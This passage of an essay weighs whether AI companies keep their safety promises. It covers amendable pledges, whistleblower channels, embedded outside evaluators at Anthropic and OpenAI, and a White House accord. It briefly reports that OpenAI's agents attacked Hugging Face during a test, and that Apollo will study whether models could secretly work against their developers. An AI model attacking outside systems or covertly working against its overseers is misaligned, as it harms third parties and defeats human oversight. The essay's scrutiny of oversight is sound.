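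The signatories mostly asked for a new built-in defence that both sides would know about before anyone needed it. They accepted that employees should protect trade secrets and use an adequate internal channel first. Such a defence is much narrower than letting an employee publish whatever she thinks the public would benefit from reading.

They also thought that, until a company set up such a channel, its staff should remain free to take their concerns to the public. A company that hasn't agreed to this could say that its employees are rewriting their own promises. But if an employee discovers a serious danger and nobody with the power to act will listen, each person in danger has a much stronger objection to her silence than the company has to her speaking. She may be wrong about the danger, however, and may have nobody outside the company she is allowed to ask. An independent body bound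 to secrecy would let her check her judgment without first breaking her promise.

### Legislator and promisor at once

Rawls's argument depended on separating the office of the legislator, who can change the rules, from that of the promisor, who is bound by them. A batter, for example, can't grant himself a fourth strike. A company that writes its own safety pledge holds both offices, so it can follow its rules until they become inconvenient and then change them.

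This makes it hard to tell a revision from a case-by-case exception. Suppose a company has promised not to train a certain kind of model without better security. On Monday it decides that training the model would be best on the whole. If it starts training on Tuesday, it breaks its promise. If the board first deletes the promise on Tuesday and training starts on Wednesday, the company has followed its procedure, but anyone who relied on the promise is no better off. An amendable pledge seems to have the defect Hobbes found in a promise to oneself, even though the company addresses it to other people.

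A pledge that a company can change still has some force. Until the company changes it, staff must comply with it and may refuse an order to ignore it. If the company has to announce the change, employees can resign, customers can complain, and legislators learn that they can no longer count on voluntary restraint. Parliaments can repeal their own laws too, and those laws still bind people. But a parliament answers to voters, and its members usually have to debate a repeal before anyone can benefit from it.

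Rawls's reply about the son and his dying father suggests also asking whether everyone who makes the same sort of promise should have the same excuse. Anthropic can ask whether AI companies should be free to drop a commitment to pause when their competitors won't pause. Competition is the main reason for wanting such a commitment, since a company without rivals would lose little by pausing. A commitment that lapses whenever rivals carry on would therefore give people the least protection under competition, when they need it most.

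Anthropic could reply that it made its pledge hoping that other companies would copy it and governments would then make it law. If everyone concerned understood this, the failure of that hope might count as a change in the background circumstances, like the worsening illness of Ross's musician. That would be a fair defence of ending a pledge offered as an experiment. It is less convincing if Anthropic, which already had powerful competitors in 2023, offered the pledge as a reason to trust it whatever those competitors did.

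A company can make its pledge harder to revise by giving somebody else a say. It might promise six months' notice of any change, or let an outside body refuse consent. OpenAI's history shows the difference this makes. Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* reports that the company removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. A mission statement describes an aim, so rewording it did not break a promise, and OpenAI needed nobody's agreement. When it restructured in October 2025, however, it signed an agreement with California's attorney general, who would presumably object if OpenAI tried to reword that agreement.

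Anthropic has argued for rules that it could not amend. *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers of the most advanced models be required to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to review them. A framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would also make developers accountable to the government. If these proposals became law, they would separate the two offices again, at least for testing and disclosure, but they would not by themselves restore the commitment to pause.

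### Evaluators with employee-level access

On 12 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. He also promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access to our systems" (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development*, 2026). The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training. Altman replied the same day that independent evaluators with "employee-like access" were a great idea and that "we will do the same".

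Both men spoke publicly for their companies at a time when many people wanted this assurance. Neither made his promise conditional on the other's. Amodei said explicitly that Anthropic was committing itself unilaterally, so it could not withdraw merely because OpenAI did less. Neither reserved the right to revise his promise, though a short post has little room for such a clause. Altman gave no date, saying only that OpenAI would share more soon.

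A month later Anthropic announced its terms with METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators published, so the terms may have improved during the negotiations.

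Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* concludes that Anthropic kept Amodei's promise, and that seems mostly right. Anthropic had presumably already promised its customers to protect their data, and few people would have understood Amodei to be offering that data to outsiders. Withholding model architecture is more debatable, because some employees obviously work with it. Nobody can yet tell whether the access will be permanent. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, have narrower access, and those in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish.

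OpenAI announced its own terms on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will send six researchers for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

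Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed these projects but thought they fell well short of what Altman had promised. He pointed out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, the first task on Amodei's list. METR had asked to examine internal incidents as well. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, as saying that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with them.

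The two sets of terms compare as follows:

| | Anthropic's terms with METR | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Permanent, according to Amodei's pledge | Short pilots, such as six weeks or four months |
| Access | Similar to the company's risk assessment teams | Material needed for an agreed assessment |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Mainly with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
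| Subjects | Risks, incidents and company practices | Alignment, safeguards and monitoring |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may dispute | OpenAI may redact confidential information |

OpenAI's assessors have some power. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, the company agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it was unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These terms are reasonable for a limited research contract, although an employee does not usually have to negotiate a list of colleagues she may talk to.

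OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The lack of standards is a good reason to allow the company some latitude about details. It does not explain the restrictions on access, because "employee-like" already sets a vague standard, which is that assessors should be able to do roughly what employees do. The company's need to protect its secrets isn't a change of circumstances, since it had the same secrets on 12 September.

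Still, Altman set no deadline, and OpenAI describes the programme as a first phase. By late November OpenAI had not kept the promise, but it still could. If the company came to treat these pilots as fulfilling the promise completely, it would be revising the promise without asking anyone. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, thought this was already happening. He called Altman's post an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalled asking colleagues why auditors were still bargaining for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI ostensibly dismissed the three for sharing information improperly during outside work on safety. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, approved staff may now be more cautious about what they tell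 an assessor, much as the signatories of the 2024 letter had feared.

### The White House accord

When OpenAI announced the assessments, it said they supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including one to "independent assessments of our safety controls", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It did not mention Altman's post. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed the accord on 29 September. The accord has no legal force, although NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it morally binding.

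Trump could well be right on Hume's, Rawls's and Scanlon's views of promising. A promise can bind without a court to enforce it, and each company signed in front of others who might rely on its signature. But the companies committed to less than Amodei and Altman had promised. A company can arrange an independent assessment of its safety controls without giving anyone permanent access or letting assessors talk freely to staff. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well have met this commitment while falling short of Altman's. If so, keeping the accord does not fulfil the earlier promise, just as Ana can't keep her promise to Ben by keeping a smaller one to his sister.

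No company can amend the accord alone, which is an advantage. Its weakness is that the main promisee, if there is one, is the White House, while the accord is supposed to protect mostly the public. Like C in Ross's deathbed case, the public stands to benefit from a promise made to somebody else. A president who wanted American companies to move faster could tell the signatories that he no longer expected them to comply, and the public would have no say.

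He could not release Altman or Amodei from what they had told everyone else on 12 September. Nobody else could easily do so either, because no one is entitled to consent for everyone who heard them. For the same reason, no particular person has the standing to insist that they keep their word, and the evaluators who might do so depend on the companies for access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators keep permanently inside the largest banks. But a bank doesn't choose its inspectors and can't remove them by changing its own policy.
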